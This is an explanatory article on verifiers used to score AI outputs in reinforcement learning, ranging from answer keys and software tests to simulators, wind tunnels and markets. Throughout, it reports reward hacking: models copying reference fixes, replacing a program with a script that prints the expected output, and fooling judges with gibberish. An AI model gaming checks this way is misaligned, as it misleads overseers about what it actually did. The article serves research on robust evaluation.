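# Real-world verifiers for AI training: physical experiments and live markets as checks on what a model produces

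## What is a verifier, and what does it mean to ground one in the real world?

A verifier is a procedure that checks an AI model's output and returns a verdict or a score. Developers use the score to evaluate how well a model did, or as a reward during training, where the model changes in response to it. Most verifiers run entirely on a computer. They compare a final answer with an answer key, run a program against a set of tests, or use a second language model to judge the output. A real-world verifier bases its verdict on a physical measurement or an event outside the developer's computers, such as the force on an object in a wind tunnel, the yield of a chemical reaction, or the profit in a trading account.

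### The training loop

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward. To train a large language model this way, the developer sets a task and the model attempts it several times. The attempts differ because the model picks its words partly at random. Each complete attempt is called a rollout. The verifier scores each rollout, and the training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the behaviour in high-scoring rollouts more likely and the behaviour in low-scoring ones less likely. The process then repeats with the next task.

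Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR, when an automatic check supplies the score. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of verifier errors, set out the arithmetic of a widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization. It compares each rollout with the others on the same task. If the rewards are r₁, r₂ and so on, the "advantage" of rollout i is, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

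Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group

A positive advantage makes the model more likely to produce that rollout again, and a negative one makes it less likely. If one of four rollouts passes, the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is about 0.43, so the passing rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If three of the four pass, each pass gets an advantage of only +0.58. A single success on a hard task therefore counts three times as much as a success on an easy one. If all four pass or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

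The formula does not distinguish deserved passes from undeserved ones, so, as Gupta and Joshi note, the algorithm amplifies whatever the verifier accepts.

### One task under three verifiers

Suppose a model is asked to design a body of a given volume with as little drag (air resistance) as possible. It outputs a file describing the shape, which a developer could score in three different ways.

The easiest way to check a low-drag body is to store a shape that engineers already know to be good and reward the model for coming close to it. This is a solution-fixed verifier, which compares an output with a stored answer or runs tests written around one known solution. Such graders are common. Epoch AI's *state of rl envs* describes a training environment that copies Excel, where the grader compares the model's spreadsheet with a reference solution. For the low-drag body, the comparison takes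 a fraction of a second. But a different shape with even lower drag fails, and a model that gains access to the stored file passes without designing anything.

A flow simulator needs no stored answer, so it can score a shape that nobody has drawn before. It divides the air around the shape into small cells, computes how the air would move, and adds up the force on the shape. Its accuracy depends on its equations and approximations, which may suit some shapes better than others. If the program underestimates the drag of ridged surfaces, ridged shapes will score better in the simulator than they perform in real air.

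The third way is to build the shape, mount it in a wind tunnel on a force balance (an instrument that measures the force on whatever it holds), and turn the reading into the reward. The reward then depends on real airflow and on a measurement channel, meaning everything between the event and the recorded score: the balance, its calibration, the software that logs the reading, and the rule that converts newtons into a reward.

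Even a perfectly accurate drag reading may not tell the people who ordered the design what they want to know. They may want a vehicle that burns less fuel in crosswinds, but the tunnel measured drag in a steady stream of air from the front. The proxy gap is the difference between what a verifier measures, however accurately, and the result people want. In *The Verification Horizon*, a paper on rewards for coding agents, the Qwen Team (2026) argues that every verifier has this gap, because people cannot measure intent directly and often cannot state it in full until they see a counterexample that shows what they left out.

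### Wrong verdicts

A verifier can go wrong in two directions. A false accept passes an output that is wrong, and a false reject fails an output that is right; the technical literature calls them false positives and false negatives. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, treat the verifier as an unreliable channel with a separate error rate for each direction. If the errors fall at random, the two rates combine into one number:

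J = 1 − (false-accept rate) − (false-reject rate)

J is the gap between the average reward for a right output and the average reward for a wrong one. A wind-tunnel test that passes 10% of bad shapes and fails 20% of good ones has a J of 0.7, so the learning signal is 70% of its full strength. The reward carries no information when J is zero and trains the model in the wrong direction when J is negative.

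The words "at random" matter here because they distinguish noise from bias. Noise varies when someone repeats the check, so it averages out, while bias stays the same. In the tunnel, turbulence causes noise and a badly calibrated balance causes bias. Some biases are harmless in training. If a balance reads 2% low for every shape, it scales all the rewards in a group alike, and the formula above cancels the error. A bias that depends on the shape does not cancel. For example, if the mounting strut shelters the rear of long bodies, they score better than they should, and the model can learn to make long bodies. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) make nearly the same distinction in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, between random errors, which are independent of what the model wrote, and systematic errors, which depend on it.

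Models can learn despite a surprising amount of random error in their rewards. Gupta and Joshi report an experiment in which researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the training questions. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.82% to 72.02% on a standard set of mathematics problems, compared with 75.85% when trained with correct rewards. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, even though J is 0.4 at that rate and the theory predicts only slower learning.

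### Why training finds errors that testing misses

Reward hacking means raising the score a verifier gives without achieving what the verifier was meant to check. The Qwen Team tre對it as a special case of the false accept, in which the model exploits a weakness in the verifier that would otherwise have had no effect.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR (2026)* gives a simple picture of how this happens. For any task, the verifier accepts a fixed set of wrong outputs, and training changes only how often the model produces them.

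Suppose one output in 10,000 triggers a false accept. A tester who examines 1,000 outputs has about a 10% chance of seeing one. Egashira and colleagues drew 256 rollouts per training step for up to 500 steps, or as many as 128,000 in all. A run of that size would produce about 13 false accepts even if the model never changed. Training also makes rewarded rollouts more likely, so each false accept makes further ones more likely. This effect is largest on hard tasks where honest attempts mostly fail. *Before the Model Learns the Bug (2026)*, a study of how to probe verifiers before training, cautions that a false-accept rate of zero in its results applies only to the cases the testers generated.

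Egashira and colleagues tested the effect on sums of decimal numbers, where they knew every right answer and could run a perfect verifier alongside ones they had deliberately made flawed. One flawed verifier accepted any output that contained the word "python". The model learned to write Python-like code followed by an invented result, and Gupta and Joshi report that its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound verifier. A second flawed verifier accepted any output containing "Certainly". Accuracy in that run levelled off at 64.3%, since a model can open with "Certainly" and then do the sum properly. The effect of a flaw depended on whether the rewarded habit interfered with the task and how often the model already showed it at the start. When the trigger worked only half the time, the model did not exploit it.

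Egashira and colleagues also planted a flaw in which the verifier accepted any answer within a fixed relative error of the true value, a rule they connect with limited measurement precision and sensor noise. By about step 50, nearly every rollout earned the reward, right or wrong, and progress stalled. They then halved the tolerance band by accepting only answers on one side of the true value. This second verifier accepted fewer wrong answers at the start, so an error rate measured before training would have favoured it. But training with it went worse, apparently because it consistently pushed the model towards overestimates or underestimates.

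These errors were planted in small models, but errors that nobody planted can behave in the same way. *Gaia2 (2026)*, which presents a benchmark for AI agents, reports that an agent trained with the benchmark's verifier as its reward learned to fill its outputs with increasingly complex code. This overwhelmed the language model acting as judge, which then accepted outputs it should have rejected. Adding a style check stopped this. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning (2026)*, a weak judge scored medical answers against lists of criteria. At first, about 39% of the newly credited criteria did not deserve the credit, and that share rose by about 25 percentage points by the end of training.

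One counterexample is *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky (2026)*, which tracked false accepts in a set of coding tests already in use. Gupta and Joshi report that these false accepts inflated the training reward by 8.37 points but changed accuracy on fresh problems by only 0.20, and that they did not become more common over 800 steps. A false accept does damage when the model can find it and produce it at will, and many never meet that condition. Gupta and Joshi suspect that tests on fixed outputs understate exploitable false accepts, but add that nobody has measured this directly in training.

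### Verifier's law

If training exploits whatever the verifier rewards, the choice of verifier also limits which tasks anyone can train a model to do. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei observes that many tasks, such as solving a sudoku, are far easier to check than to do. His "verifier's law" holds that the ease of training an AI on a task "is proportional to how verifiable the task is". He lists five properties that make a task verifiable. The right-hand column below compares them with checks that depend on the physical world or a market.

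| Property | What Wei asks for | Real-world checks |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees on what a good solution is | Usually present: a force or a profit is a number anyone can read |
| Fast to verify | A few seconds per solution | Usually missing: someone must build the part, run the assay or wait for the event |
| Scalable to verify | Many solutions at the same time | Usually missing: instruments, materials and capital are limited |
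| Low noise | The verdict follows the quality of the solution as closely as possible | Varies: good for a force balance, poor for a week of trading |
| Continuous reward | It is easy to rank many solutions to one problem | Usually present: drag, yield and profit all come on a scale |

Real-world verifiers usually fall short on speed and scale. In Wei's extreme example, anyone can propose a novel diet in a sentence, but it would take years to find out whether it benefits a general population. He thinks progress has been much faster in the digital world than in the physical one because iteration is faster there. His "low noise" criterion is also broader than the sense of noise used above. It requires a tight link between verdict and quality, which bias or a proxy gap can break as easily as scatter can.

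Willison (2025) quotes a shorter list from Andrej Karpathy, another AI researcher, who says a model can practise in an environment that is resettable, efficient and rewardable. Resettability is an addition to Wei's list. A wind tunnel can be reset, since each new shape is tested in much the same air, but a market can't, because no one can trade the same day again.

Wei's evidence for the law is that most AI benchmarks are easy to verify and that models have solved most of them. But he also says that benchmarks lacking the first four properties would be unlikely to become popular. The benchmarks therefore include few hard-to-verify tasks on which the law could have failed, so it is better read as a rule of thumb. Wei also points out that people can make a task easier to check by preparing an answer key or a good set of tests in advance, but this turns the check into a solution-fixed verifier.

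### A ladder of verification signals

Wei asks how easily a check can drive training. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, instead ranks checks by how far their verdicts should be trusted. It sorts them into eight tiers, with the strongest at the top, using two criteria: soundness and resistance to gaming. A check is sound if a passing verdict means that the claim is true, and it resists gaming if a system cannot pass without establishing the claim.

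| Tier | Check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| I | Formal verifier, a program that checks proofs step by step | Theorem proving |
| II | Executable tests and rewards for intermediate steps | Coding agents |
| III | Physical instrument or simulator | Robotic laboratories, physics |
| IV | Grounding in citations and sources | Literature reviews |
| V | Proxy rewards and learned verifiers | Research loops driven by an internal metric |
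| VI | Judgment of human experts | Human–AI collaboration |
| VII | Weak signals between agents, and logs | Multi-agent systems |
| VIII | The model's own judgment | Language models as judges |

In the third row, Ding and colleagues put the wind tunnel on the same tier as the flow simulator and below the software test, which is awkward for anyone who considers contact with reality the strongest check. They rank both tiers below formal proof because a wrong mechanism can produce a correct number. An instrument, for example, confirms that a result occurred but does not test the explanation for it. The same reason applies to software tests, so it does not explain why they rank above the wind tunnel. Yet later in the survey, Ding and colleagues call physical experiments the strongest grounding available to a research agent, limited by the instruments used and the range of conditions tried.

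The two positions are more compatible than they seem. Each tier stands for the strongest check that a field of research allows, so the ladder compares fields rather than ranking three ways of checking one claim. A coding agent's claim is about what a program does, and running the program checks that directly, although a faulty program can still pass a limited set of tests. No test on a computer can check the drag of a new shape as directly. The drag has to be compared with a stored answer, a simulation or a measurement. Ding and colleagues put simulation and measurement in the same tier, which leaves open which of them deserves more trust.

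JonLuca, a blogger who argues for using financial markets as a training signal, contrasts text, which is full of explanations written after the fact, with prices, which reflect predictions people committed to beforehand. He concedes that markets are noisy, manipulated and often wrong. Proposals like his rest on the general claim that a real-world verifier has no stored answer for a model to copy and no modelling error for it to exploit. That claim does not cover the gap between what is measured and what is wanted, the cost of each verdict, or tampering with the measurement.

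## What goes wrong when a verifier is fixed to a known solution?

Verifiers fixed to a known solution come in two common forms. In mathematics, a program compares the model's final answer with a stored one. In programming, the developer usually takes a change that a human programmer made to real software and runs the tests that came with it on the model's version. Both checks are fast and inexpensive, so a developer can run them on every rollout in a training run. They also nearly always give the same output the same verdict, but that consistency does not protect against bias.

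### Right answers that fail

The same answer can be written in different forms, such as 90° and 0.5π, or 3 hours and 180 minutes. Programs that match answers handle this with hand-written rules, which never cover every case. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three widely used matching programs on questions from four mathematics datasets, using the language model GPT-4o to label which answers were right. More than 99% of the answers the programs accepted were right, but the programs rejected 14% of right answers on average. This false-reject rate reached 22% on the hardest of the four datasets and exceeded 40% on general science questions. It was also higher for stronger models, which solve harder questions whose answers the rules are more likely to misjudge.

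Software tests can reject right answers for reasons that are harder to spot. In the SWE-bench benchmark, a model has to fix a bug described in a report from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The grader runs two sets of tests that the model can't see. The first set fails on the old code and passes once the bug is fixed. The second passes both before and after the fix, so a failure there shows that the model has damaged other parts of the software. In 2024 OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of these problems and kept 500 that they judged sound, under the name SWE-bench Verified.

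The review missed many flawed problems. Engineers re-examined 138 of the 500 problems for OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) and found that at least 59.4% of the 138 had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible to pass. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests accepted only one particular implementation. One of these problems is to make a diagram tool read type hints. The human fix added a function named `get_annotation`, which the tests import but the problem never mentions, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. One description covers a single bug, while its tests cover three.

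OpenAI chose the 138 problems because its o3 model had failed to solve them consistently over 64 attempts, and a problem with broken tests is much more likely to end up in that group than one with sound tests. The 59.4% amounts to about 82 problems, so if the engineers judged those correctly, the rate for the full 500 is at least 16%. The other 362 problems can't be impossible, since o3 solved them consistently. Their tests might still reject some right solutions or accept wrong ones, but an audit of failures would rarely reveal this.

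OpenAI advised developers to switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks, but withdrew that advice five months later. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports OpenAI's July 2026 audit, in which an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of the flagged tasks broken (27.4% of all public tasks), while engineers, with five reviewing each task, judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the whole public set is broken, although neither review covered the 445 unflagged tasks. An independent audit of the full set, described in the LessWrong post *swe bench pro is even worse*, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%.

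Models can pass some broken tasks. The best models had scored 80.3%, so even on the lower count, at least 7.7% of the tasks were both broken and passed. Some of these probably had tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix, which the engineers named as the most common fault in 9.4% of the benchmark. According to OpenAI, other tests were too strict because programmers wrote them to confirm one specific change, not to define every acceptable solution.

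### Answers the model has seen before

A model that has memorized the reference implementation can easily pass a test that requires it. GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified problems OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the description doesn't explicitly specify, and the model's written reasoning shows that it recalled the name from the software's release notes. Every frontier model OpenAI probed could reproduce the human fix or the exact wording of the problem for at least some tasks.

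Models can also look up the reference solution and copy it, which is the safest way to pass when a grader's tests are too strict. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports that one frontier model copied the reference solution word for word from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When the researchers blocked access to GitHub, the model solved only 237 of those tasks.

### Wrong answers that pass

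A set of tests checks a program on only a few inputs. Dan and colleagues describe a SWE-Bench Pro task in which the model has to add a cache, which stores results for later use. The tests cover only what happens when something goes wrong, so a cache that never stores anything passes.

In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) measured how common such passes are on SWE-bench Verified. They wrote extra tests for code that the original tests never reached, then generated plausible but wrong fixes to find what the tests still missed. The stronger tests rejected 19.78% of the previously passing fixes from the top 30 agents. The leading agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, and the agent dropped to fifth place.

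Most of those agents were presumably trying to fix the bug. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) tested agents that were trying to cheat. They told three frontier models to pass the checks on 1,968 tasks without doing the work. The tasks came from five benchmarks in which an agent types commands into a computer, and the models couldn't see the verifier's code. A language model then sorted the passing attempts into cheats and honest solutions. The researchers found no honest solutions wrongly labelled as cheats in the first 49 tasks they checked by hand. The models cheated successfully on 323 tasks, or 16%. One task was to set up a virtual display with three resolutions, which a standard program should then list. An agent replaced that program with a script that prints the three expected lines.

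The 16% is the share of tasks that a model can cheat on when told to, not the rate at which models cheat unprompted. That rate depends on the model and on how hard the task is to solve honestly. Training can also push a model to cheat without any instruction to do so.

### Replacing the matching rules with a judge

One remedy for false rejects is to have a language model review answers that fail the matching rules, since it can recognise that 0.5π and 90° are the same angle. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model this way. It averaged 57.3% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 55.0% when they trained with the matching rules alone.

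They then trained the judge on labelled examples, which improved its performance on a fixed set of answers. It accepted more of the correct answers, and a larger share of the answers it accepted were correct. But after about 450 iterations of training a model against this judge, its reward rose sharply and diverged from the reward given by GPT-4o, which served as an independent judge. By the end of the run, GPT-4o's reward had fallen steeply. The model had learned to answer with a single character, such as an opening curly bracket, or with long stretches of gibberish, and the trained judge accepted both.

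The kind of judge made a large difference. The one that failed wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict, and the text of an answer can steer that reasoning. Huang and colleagues also trained against xVerify, which returns only a verdict, and its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout. An untrained reasoning judge was also not exploited during training, although meaningless symbols fooled it about 24% of the time in a separate test. Huang and colleagues suspect that the model being trained was too weak to discover this flaw. If so, a stronger model might discover it.

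*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this to rubrics, which are lists of criteria for answers that have no single correct form. It compares the weak judge described earlier, whose undeserved credits multiplied during training, with a much stronger one. Under the stronger judge, 15–21% of newly credited criteria in medicine were undeserved, and the share did not grow. But when frontier models compared whole answers without the rubric, they preferred those from the model before training. Training had made the answers more complete but less factually correct, relevant and concise. A stronger judge applies the listed criteria more accurately, but it can't make up for criteria missing from the rubric.

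In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to explain why an access-control policy had allowed or blocked a request, by citing features of the request. The policies were simple enough for a program to work out exactly which features mattered, so the researchers knew the true quality of every explanation. The damage came from a checker that tested only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, while a language-model judge did no harm. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when three decided the outcome. Its reward reached 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Arunkumar and colleagues conclude that a model exploits a verifier that is too lenient about something the model can easily do more of. They tested this on one family of tasks with models of about 4 billion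 parameters, and the size of the damage varied between repeats.

### The ceiling

A stored answer records what somebody knew when they stored it. This does no harm when a question has one right answer, such as the value of an integral, but a low-drag body can always be improved. If the verifier rewards closeness to the stored shape, a better shape scores lower than a copy. The developer could instead pass any shape that performs at least as well as the stored one, but a better shape would then earn the same reward as one that barely qualifies, so training would not favour it.

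This ceiling comes from how the verifier uses the reference, and a computer-based check can avoid it. In KernelBench, models must write fast programs for graphics processors. The verifier compares each program's output with that of a reference program, but the reward is the measured speed-up. The reference doesn't limit that reward, so a program faster than anything people have written earns more than one that only matches the fastest human-written program.

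Direct experiments on the ceiling are hard to find. The closest is another of Arunkumar and colleagues' runs, in which the verifier checked only whether the model had named the right decision, not its reasons. Nearly every rollout soon passed, which left 137 of the 150 training steps with no learning signal. The model's explanations ended with a score of 0.714, slightly worse than at the start. Training with the exact score raised them to an average of 0.871, so the model could have improved, but the verifier could not reward that improvement.

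A model trained against a fixed answer key may still be able to do more than the verifier can credit. It may pick up general skills from solved problems and use them on an unsolved one, but the answer key can't confirm that the new result is right or reward the model for finding it.

### Hardening the tests

Developers can repair tests, and the repairs work. Zhong and colleagues automated this with three AI agents. A "hacker" tries to pass the verifier without solving the task. If it succeeds, a "fixer" changes the verifier to block the trick, and a "solver" attempts the task honestly to check that a real solution still passes. If the solver fails, the loop discards the change. The cycle repeats until the hacker finds no more tricks or the budget runs out. The hacker can read the verifier's code, which gives it an advantage over the agents that the verifier will later check. Fixes to shared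 code spread from one task to the others.

They ran the loop with Gemini 3 Flash, a relatively weak model, and then attacked the repaired verifiers with stronger ones.

| Test of the verifier | KernelBench, before → after | Terminal Bench, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks by Gemini 3.1 Pro, no hints | 76% → 0% | 39% → 17% |
| Attacks that follow published exploits | 62% → 0% | 50% → 39% |
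| Honest attempts that pass | 98% → 98% | 76% → 65% |

The last row shows that the repaired verifiers failed more honest attempts on Terminal Bench. On KernelBench, Zhong and colleagues had saved time by using the stored reference solution as the solver. The reference never calls a standard function that most honest solutions use, so the loop did not detect a problem when the fixer blocked that function along with the exploits. The final verifier stopped every attack but also failed every honest attempt. The clean KernelBench result came only after the researchers had the fixer relax two of its defences.

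Hardened tests for software have the same weakness. Yu and colleagues used the human fix for each task to help generate their new tests. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) notes that in 53 of the 500 tasks, some of these tests depended on details of that fix. Yu and colleagues revised or removed those tests before reporting their results. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* (2026) describes 493 new tests built from counterexamples to fixes that language models had labelled wrong. Two people checked 15 of those labels, and one agreed with 10 while the other agreed with 12. If the disputed fixes were right, the new tests may reject correct fixes.

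Dan and colleagues took a more careful and labor-intensive approach to SWE-Bench Pro. Their 23 engineers spent 404 hours on the work and repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks. They rarely changed the tests, and mostly added missing requirements to the instructions or fixed the grading scripts. When they corrected a task's requirements, a second engineer who had never seen the reference solution wrote a fix from the new text, and the repair counted only if that fix passed. The graders also now run each fix in a fresh copy of the software, so an agent can't tamper with the machine that scores it. The engineers dropped nearly all the tasks whose tests were too weak, rather than writing new tests for them.

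Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4% on the 642 remaining tasks. The repairs removed many false rejects and showed that the benchmark had little left to measure in frontier models. *The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed reward stays effective as models improve, so developers have to keep rebuilding the verifier. A hardening loop fits that advice, but it blocks only the exploits that its hacker finds. Some tasks can't be fixed by any patch. Zhong and colleagues describe one that requires an agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it, where the result looks the same as an ordinary deletion from inside the test environment.

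### Formal proof

The formal proof checker, at the top of the verification ladder, is the strongest counterexample to the ceiling argument. It checks each step of a proof against fixed rules, so the developer has to supply only the statement to prove, not a known proof. The checker will accept a valid proof even if nobody has found it before or it looks nothing like known proofs. It is also very hard to fool. Lean, a widely used proof language, has a placeholder that lets an author skip a step, but a simple scan can find it.

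*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) applied formal proof to the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. In one problem, the edges of a plot cut off part of the data. The formal specification requires the plot's bounding box to contain every point and each side to touch one. A proof covers every possible set of points, while a test would try only a few. About a quarter of the Claude Opus 4.8 fixes that passed all the hidden tests had counterexamples.

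The difficulty then shifts to writing the specification. When Ma and colleagues gave the model a correct one, it solved 95.1% of the problems, up from 85.0%. When the model had to write its own, it did no better than with none. They report that only 56% of the model's specifications passed an audit, and their breakdown by outcome seems to imply that fewer than half did. Usually, the faulty ones covered only part of the required behaviour, so the checker could correctly verify that a wrong program satisfied them, which is a proxy gap. Ma and colleagues consulted the human fix when they wrote the correct specifications, so this use of formal proof still began from a known solution.

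A proof also depends on assumptions about whatever it doesn't verify. Ma and colleagues wrote axioms describing the behaviour of the existing software that each fix calls. They tested those axioms by running the real code on many inputs, but did not verify the software itself. For the low-drag body, the axioms would be equations for airflow. A proof could establish that a shape has low drag if air obeys those equations, but only a measurement can show how closely the air around a real body follows them.

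## What does a simulator miss that a wind tunnel measures?

A flow simulator and a wind tunnel can both score designs that are better than any stored answer, but both are proxies for what people usually care about, the drag on a full-size vehicle in use. Their errors come from different sources, and they differ in whether repeating a check can reveal those errors.

### How each produces a drag figure

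Engineers usually express drag as a coefficient, so that they can compare bodies of different sizes at different speeds:

C_d = F ÷ (½ρU²A)

Here F is the drag force, ρ the fluid density, U the flow speed and A a reference area, often the area of the body seen from the front.

A simulator computes F by approximately solving the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, in each of its cells. Turbulence makes this hard because the smallest eddies around a car are a fraction of a millimetre across, and following all of them would take far more cells than an ordinary engineering project can handle. Most industrial programs therefore compute only the average flow and represent the eddies with a turbulence model, a set of formulas that researchers tuned to previously measured flows. Large-eddy simulation, which needs more computing time, calculates the big eddies and models only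 the small ones.

Turbulence models tend to be least reliable where the flow separates, breaking away from the surface and leaving a churning wake. Blunt bodies get most of their drag from separation, so the error can vary a lot from one shape to the next. The mesh, or arrangement of cells, adds its own error because coarse cells blur the thin layer of air next to the surface. Engineers test for this by refining the mesh until the drag figure stops changing. This test shows that the program has solved its equations properly, but it does not remove any error in the turbulence model.

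A wind tunnel needs no turbulence model, since real air flows past the body. But a scale model in a tunnel can behave differently from a car on a road or an aircraft in flight. The usual measure of scale is the Reynolds number, which is speed times size divided by the fluid's viscosity (its resistance to flowing, relative to its density). At speeds well below that of sound, two bodies of the same shape have the same flow pattern if their Reynolds numbers match. A quarter-scale model in ordinary air needs four times the full-size vehicle's speed to match, which is often impractical. In *Real-time reinforcement learning for turbulent state-dependent control in a bluff-body wake*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2025) tested a simplified car 0.6 metres long at Reynolds numbers from 86,400 to 518,400. By the same definition, a car 1.8 metres wide travelling at 30 metres per second has a Reynolds number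 of about 3.6 million. Zhang, Xia and colleagues cite earlier studies that found similar wakes on larger bodies, but accept that the amount of drag may differ.

The tunnel's walls squeeze the air as it passes the model, which speeds the air up and changes the drag. Zhang and colleagues' model blocked 1.88% of the tunnel's cross-section, which is small enough for the effect to be minor. Mounts disturb the flow too, so the researchers put the force balance beneath a raised floor, out of the airstream. A balance's zero point can also drift during a long session. Their reward compared the drag in each run with a baseline measured while the controls were at rest, which should cancel slow drift. Engineers often correct for walls and mounts with formulas, so a tunnel's final drag figure may depend partly on calculation.

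### Picking the best of 1,000 designs

Even if a simulator's errors are zero on average, choosing the design with the best score favours designs whose errors happen to be flattering. Suppose an AI model proposes 1,000 designs, and the verifier gives each one

score = true value + error

A higher value means less drag. The true values and the errors are independent, and both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

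Variance is the square of the standard deviation, and the variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the expected top score is 3.24 × √2 ≈ 4.58. True value and error contribute equally to the spread, so each accounts on average for half of any score. The winning design therefore has an expected true value of 2.29 and an expected error of 2.29 in its favour.

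A deterministic simulator makes the same error every time it runs the same shape, so rerunning it on the winning shape gives 4.58 again. Retesting that shape in a wind tunnel with independent noise of the same size gives 2.29 on average, which shows that 4.58 was too high.

But if the developer tests each design only once, the tunnel is no better than the simulator for choosing among them, since its errors are just as large. Averaging four runs per design improves the choice by cutting the variance of the noise from 1 to 0.25. The expected true value of the chosen design is 3.24 ÷ √(1 + v), where v is the remaining error variance, so it rises from 2.29 to 2.90.

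Repeated runs of the same shape do not average out a tunnel's bias. The last row below assumes that half of the tunnel's error variance comes from a bias that is fixed for each shape, perhaps because the mount shelters some shapes from the airflow more than others.

| Verifier used to choose the design | Expected top score | Average retest with the same verifier | Expected true value |
|---|---|---|---|
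| Perfect | 3.24 | 3.24 | 3.24 |
| Deterministic simulator | 4.58 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| Tunnel, one run per design | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 |
| Tunnel, four runs per design | 3.62 | 2.90 | 2.90 |
| Partly biased tunnel, four runs per design | 4.13 | 3.81 | 2.54 |

In the last row, a retest in the same tunnel exposes only a small part of the exaggeration. To find the rest, the developer would have to change the mount or use another tunnel.

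The calculation treats each design's error as independent. In practice, similar shapes have similar errors, so training can shift the model's whole output towards a family of shapes that the simulator scores too highly, such as ridged ones. Training also tries many more than 1,000 designs. With a million designs, the expected top score rises to 6.88 and the expected true value to 3.44, so the overestimate grows from 2.29 to 3.44 even though the chosen design is better.

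Assuming a normal distribution is also mild, because very large errors are then rare. Suppose the simulator has a bug that adds 10 points to one design in 1,000, regardless of quality. A design with this bonus outscores nearly every other design. When the model proposes 1,000 designs, the expected true value of the chosen design falls from 2.29 to just under 1. Backtests, which test trading strategies on past prices, exaggerate how good the best strategy is in much the same way.

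### Physics engines with bugs

Large errors of this kind do occur in physics engines, the programs that simulate moving bodies and collisions. In *Evolving Virtual Creatures* (1994), Karl Sims used mutation and selection to produce simulated animals that could swim and walk. He warned that such creatures inevitably end up exploiting any bug that leaks energy into the simulation, and even rounding errors.

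*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2020) collects many such cases from researchers. In one, an evolutionary program designed soft robots to move across a floor. The physics engine advanced time in small steps, and some robots sank into the floor between one step and the next. The engine then pushed them out with a force that gave them free energy.

A bias in a flow simulator can be harder to notice than a bug in a physics engine. Anyone who watches a recording can see that a simulated robot is exploiting a physics bug, but a simulated body with 5% too little drag looks normal.

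Simulators that learn from video can make similar errors. Robot developers use these "world models" to generate footage of what a robot would do, then judge the footage. In *No Free Checker*, a survey of about 150 ways to verify robot behaviour, Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) note that the footage can show a task succeeding where the real robot would have failed.

They also note that ordinary simulators have an advantage in measurement, because a program can read the exact position of every simulated object and check directly whether a cup is on a shelf. A real robot is subject to real physics, but the verifier has to infer whether the cup is there from cameras and other imperfect sensors, which is less reliable.

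### Training in a towing tank

In *Reinforcement learning for bluff body active flow control in experiments and simulations*, Fan, Yang and colleagues (2020) trained controllers both in real water and in a simulator. For the water experiments, they used a towing tank, where a carriage pulled a cylinder 5 centimetres in diameter through still water. Behind it were two much thinner cylinders. Spinning the thin cylinders fast enough, in the right directions, draws the flow back towards the main cylinder and narrows its wake, which reduces drag.

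Each run lasted 40 seconds. Ten times a second, the controller received the measured forces and chose the two spin speeds. The reward fell as drag rose and, less steeply, as the sideways force rose. After each run, the carriage returned to the start and the researchers let the water settle for two minutes, which brought the total time per run to three to four minutes.

The preprint *Reinforcement Learning for Active Flow Control in Experiments* (2020) reports 169 tests at fixed spin speeds. The drag coefficient was 1.17 with the thin cylinders still and 0.72 at the best setting. The controller got close to 0.72 after about ten runs, or half an hour, without using data from those tests.

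This success depended on how the researchers processed the readings and defined the reward. Without a filter to smooth the force signal, the controller had not learned to use one of the thin cylinders properly after 200 runs. Averaging out the noise would have taken more runs than the experiment included. With the filter restored but no penalty for sideways force, drag stayed at about 0.83 for nearly 100 runs before it fell to 0.72.

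In another task, the reward was the power saved by lower drag minus the power lost to friction on the spinning cylinders. Fan and colleagues measured the drag but calculated the friction from a standard formula. An error in that formula would have biased the reward towards the wrong spin speed on every run, just as an error in a simulator would.

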